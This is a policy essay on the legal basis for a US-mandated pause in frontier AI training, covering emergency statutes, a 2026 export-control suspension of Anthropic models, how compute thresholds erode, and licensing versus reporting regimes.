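The AI Futures Project says that the US government could already require companies to slow down, with little setup time, but it names no statute that would allow this. It accepts that some of its proposals, and an agency with the power to compel audits, may need approval from Congress. It mentions the Defense Production Act only as a possible way to restrict the supply of computing.

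A reader's long comment under the AI Futures Project's post challenged the claim. The comment is not a vetted legal opinion, but the obstacles it describes are real. No existing statute mentions training runs or capability limits, so a president would have to rely on general powers. One candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, but the Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that it did not authorise the President's tariffs. Another is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct scarce goods to national defence. The government usually uses it to increase factory production, whereas a pause would require using it to limit what data centres do.

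Published analysis supports the same conclusion. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considered whether a president could make the vetting of models compulsory, and rejected the emergency powers Act and the Communications Act, which left the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that President Biden had already stretched that Act too far in his 2023 order on AI. In February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act to obtain Anthropic's technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, concluded that the statute's ambiguities "cut both ways". Hegseth wanted the company to supply something, which is closer to the Act's purpose than a pause is.

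The critic also estimated that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule, including one to two years for an agency to publish a draft and answer comments. That estimate looks too long for an emergency. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, and it could write a threshold into the law instead of waiting for an agency to choose one. Agencies can also skip the usual comment period when they issue export controls, which is why the November rule took effect three days after its release. But even a one-year process would be too slow if the strongest outside developer were four months behind and the signatories had already stopped.

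Another commenter pointed to a weakness in the plan for auditors. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, has had employee-like access at Anthropic, but only with the company's permission. A company could withdraw that permission once an audit threatened to hold up a training run. Bank examiners have a legal right of access. A licence would give auditors similar protection, since a developer that shut them out would lose its permission to train.

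### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted two frontier models without their developer's consent. A letter from the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order covered its own foreign employees. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

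The Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The letter followed reports that Amazon security researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The Department has not published evidence that would settle the dispute.

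The government then relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it dropped the licence requirement. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI had meanwhile delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

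The order's legal basis was uncertain. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a user's question releases a model, because the user never sees its weights or code. Regulators have long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The regulation the letter cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government's authority plausible. It was clearest for the weights and weakest for access to the running model. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. A week later the Department lifted the order, leaving a court much less reason to decide the question.

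Ten days before the letter, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes a clause in the order that disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits only its own section of the order, so it did not stop the Department from using export controls.

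The episode is encouraging for a pause because it shows how quickly the Department can act. It could send the same letter to Thinking Machines or Microsoft, whether or not they had signed an agreement, and the company would have to obey within hours. But the order controlled who could use a model and did not forbid Anthropic from training another one. Such an order would slow down a laboratory that lost its foreign researchers, but that is a clumsy way to enforce a pause. It would hardly affect a laboratory with only American staff and no customers. The rules also exclude software that a company has already published, so a letter could not recall open weights.

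### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

A compute threshold has to be a number, and the number becomes less strict as developers learn to do more with the same computing. If developers need *g* times less computing each year to reach a given level of capability, the computing needed after *t* years is:

computing needed = original computing / gᵗ

The table applies this to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today. The last column is the same for any starting point because the formula depends only on the ratio.

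| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until a tenth of the computing is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |

If the computing needed for the same result fell by a factor of three each year, a developer that needs 32,000 H100s for 90 days today would need about 3,600 after two years, and the rental cost would fall from $140 million to about $16 million. If it fell by a factor of six each year, the developer would need about 900 H100s, at a rental cost of about $4 million. Costs would fall this much even if chips got no cheaper.

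The true rate is uncertain. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, so three times is close to the central estimate and six times is slightly above the range. The estimate is based on language models released up to 2023, before AI systems did much of the research. If efficiency research now went twice as fast, a gain of three times a year would become nine times. A pause would slow the gains, because some of them come from the signatories' own research.

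Today's frontier models take roughly 10²⁷ operations to train, ten times a 10²⁶ threshold. The last column therefore also gives the time before an outside developer could build a model as good as today's best without a licence. A fixed threshold would probably keep such models under the licensing requirement for a one-year pause, at least if developers train them from scratch. Distillation could get a developer below the threshold much sooner.

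For a longer pause, the agency would have to lower the threshold. Every six months it would divide the threshold by the square root of the yearly gain in efficiency, or about 1.7 if efficiency triples each year. If the agency assumed that efficiency tripled each year but it actually grew sixfold, the threshold would be four times too high after two years. A lower threshold would also bring in many more applicants. At 10²⁵ operations, the agency would be licensing projects that cost about $14 million, including some that a European university could run on a national supercomputer.

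### Computing used after the initial training

A second weakness is that developers now get much of the improvement in their models from computing used after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Caputo warned in early 2025 that this would undermine laws built around large pretraining runs. He suspected that pretraining was reaching its limit, and cited estimates that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of usable text and that leading models had already trained on about 15 trillion. That suspicion looks premature, since companies have kept scaling up pretraining. But his point about the law does not depend on it, because other kinds of computing now matter too.

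Some of that computing goes into reinforcement learning. A licensing rule can count it toward a model's training total if the law says so, as California's SB 53 does, but a developer that starts from an open model may need to do little computing of its own. Some also goes into running models to answer questions, which can improve a reasoning model's results without adding to its training total. A company that ran 10,000 H100s for a year to answer its own researchers' questions would use about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations without needing a training licence.

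Supplier licences handle this better than training licences, because the operator counts chips regardless of their use. Biden's 2023 order used a similar measure for its reports on very large clusters. But a licence that covered all large-scale use would also cover a bank or a film studio with a big cluster. To exempt them, the agency would have to judge what they did with the chips, which a simple count was supposed to make unnecessary.

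### Objections to licensing

Licensing could be expensive for newcomers. A start-up that had already rented 32,000 chips would pay about $46 million for them to sit idle during a 30-day review. It could avoid most of this cost by applying before the rental began, and a fixed deadline for the review would let it plan. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, makes a similar argument for reviews before release, which could run alongside the tests that companies already do. He adds that a scheduled review costs customers less than a surprise 18-day shutdown.

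The larger burden during a pause is being refused a licence. Leading companies would bear it too, provided the law set the same ceiling for everyone. A law that instead limited the number of licences would be much worse for newcomers, because established companies would probably get them first and could then keep rivals out by holding on to them.

**The licensing body would have too much power.** An agency that could refuse any large training run could favour its friends or punish a company it disliked. The Fable episode makes this fear reasonable. The order came three months after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, also complained about "the government picking the customers". Sacks reportedly feared that even a voluntary review could become licensing, and according to Lawfare he helped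 persuade Trump to postpone an earlier version of the June order.

Rasser draws the opposite lesson from the same events. Amazon's chief executive had taken his researchers' findings to the treasury secretary, and officials decided in private and published no finding. Rasser argues that an agency under a proper statute would be harder to capture than this private process. He would give its leaders fixed and staggered terms, fund it with public money instead of industry fees, and require written findings that a court could review. An emergency order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. The agency could require a patch or limit access before it withdrew a model.

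Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would restrict the power to block a model to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The AI Futures Project considers limits on computing harder to abuse than judgements about risk, because they apply to all frontier companies equally and a breach is easier to prove. This supports a numerical ceiling during a pause, even though a number is a cruder measure of danger.

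These safeguards need money and staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, has about 30 employees and has received roughly $30 million since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year. A licensing agency would also be a target for spies because it would hold the training plans of every major developer.

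**It would not stop foreign developers.** This is the hardest objection to answer. Moonshot does not need an American licence to train in Beijing, so a domestic system would hold back Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence but not Chinese laboratories. Chip controls would slow those laboratories, and a supplier licence would make the controls easier to enforce if the government applied it to data centres abroad. Rasser hopes that allies would recognise American reviews and eventually align their export controls, starting with the ten governments in a network of testing institutes. He admits that many of them now find American decisions unpredictable. The AI Futures Project accepts that slowing US companies alone could gain "at most a year or so", but thinks a year of good safety work would be worthwhile.

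### Licences compared with reporting duties

Lawmakers have so far preferred reporting requirements to licensing. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety information. It also provides for independent verification and would override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years. The revenue threshold would exclude a start-up with no sales, as the heavier duties in state laws do.

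Merger law offers a middle option. Under a 1976 law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. If officials object, they must ask a court to stop the deal. Congress could apply the same procedure to training runs.

| | Reporting only | Notice and waiting period | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a developer may start training | At once | When the waiting period ends | When the agency approves |
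| If the agency does nothing | The run goes ahead | The run goes ahead | The run cannot start, unless the law sets a deadline |
| Who has to make the case | Nobody | The government, in court | The developer, to the agency |
| Effect on an outside developer during a pause | Officials know about the run | Officials can delay it and try to stop it | Officials can refuse it |

Reporting costs less than licensing, and a hostile or incompetent agency can do less harm with it. It would also show Congress how many developers are approaching the frontier and how fast the amount of computing they need is falling. An agency would need that evidence to set a sensible threshold. Waiting periods keep most of these advantages, but the statute would have to give judges a legal standard for stopping a training run, such as the capability ceiling in the pause.

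A licence is slower and riskier to set up, but it is the only one of the three that makes an unapproved run illegal from the start. That matters because a 90-day run reported by an outside developer on the day it began would probably finish before Congress could pass a law to stop it.
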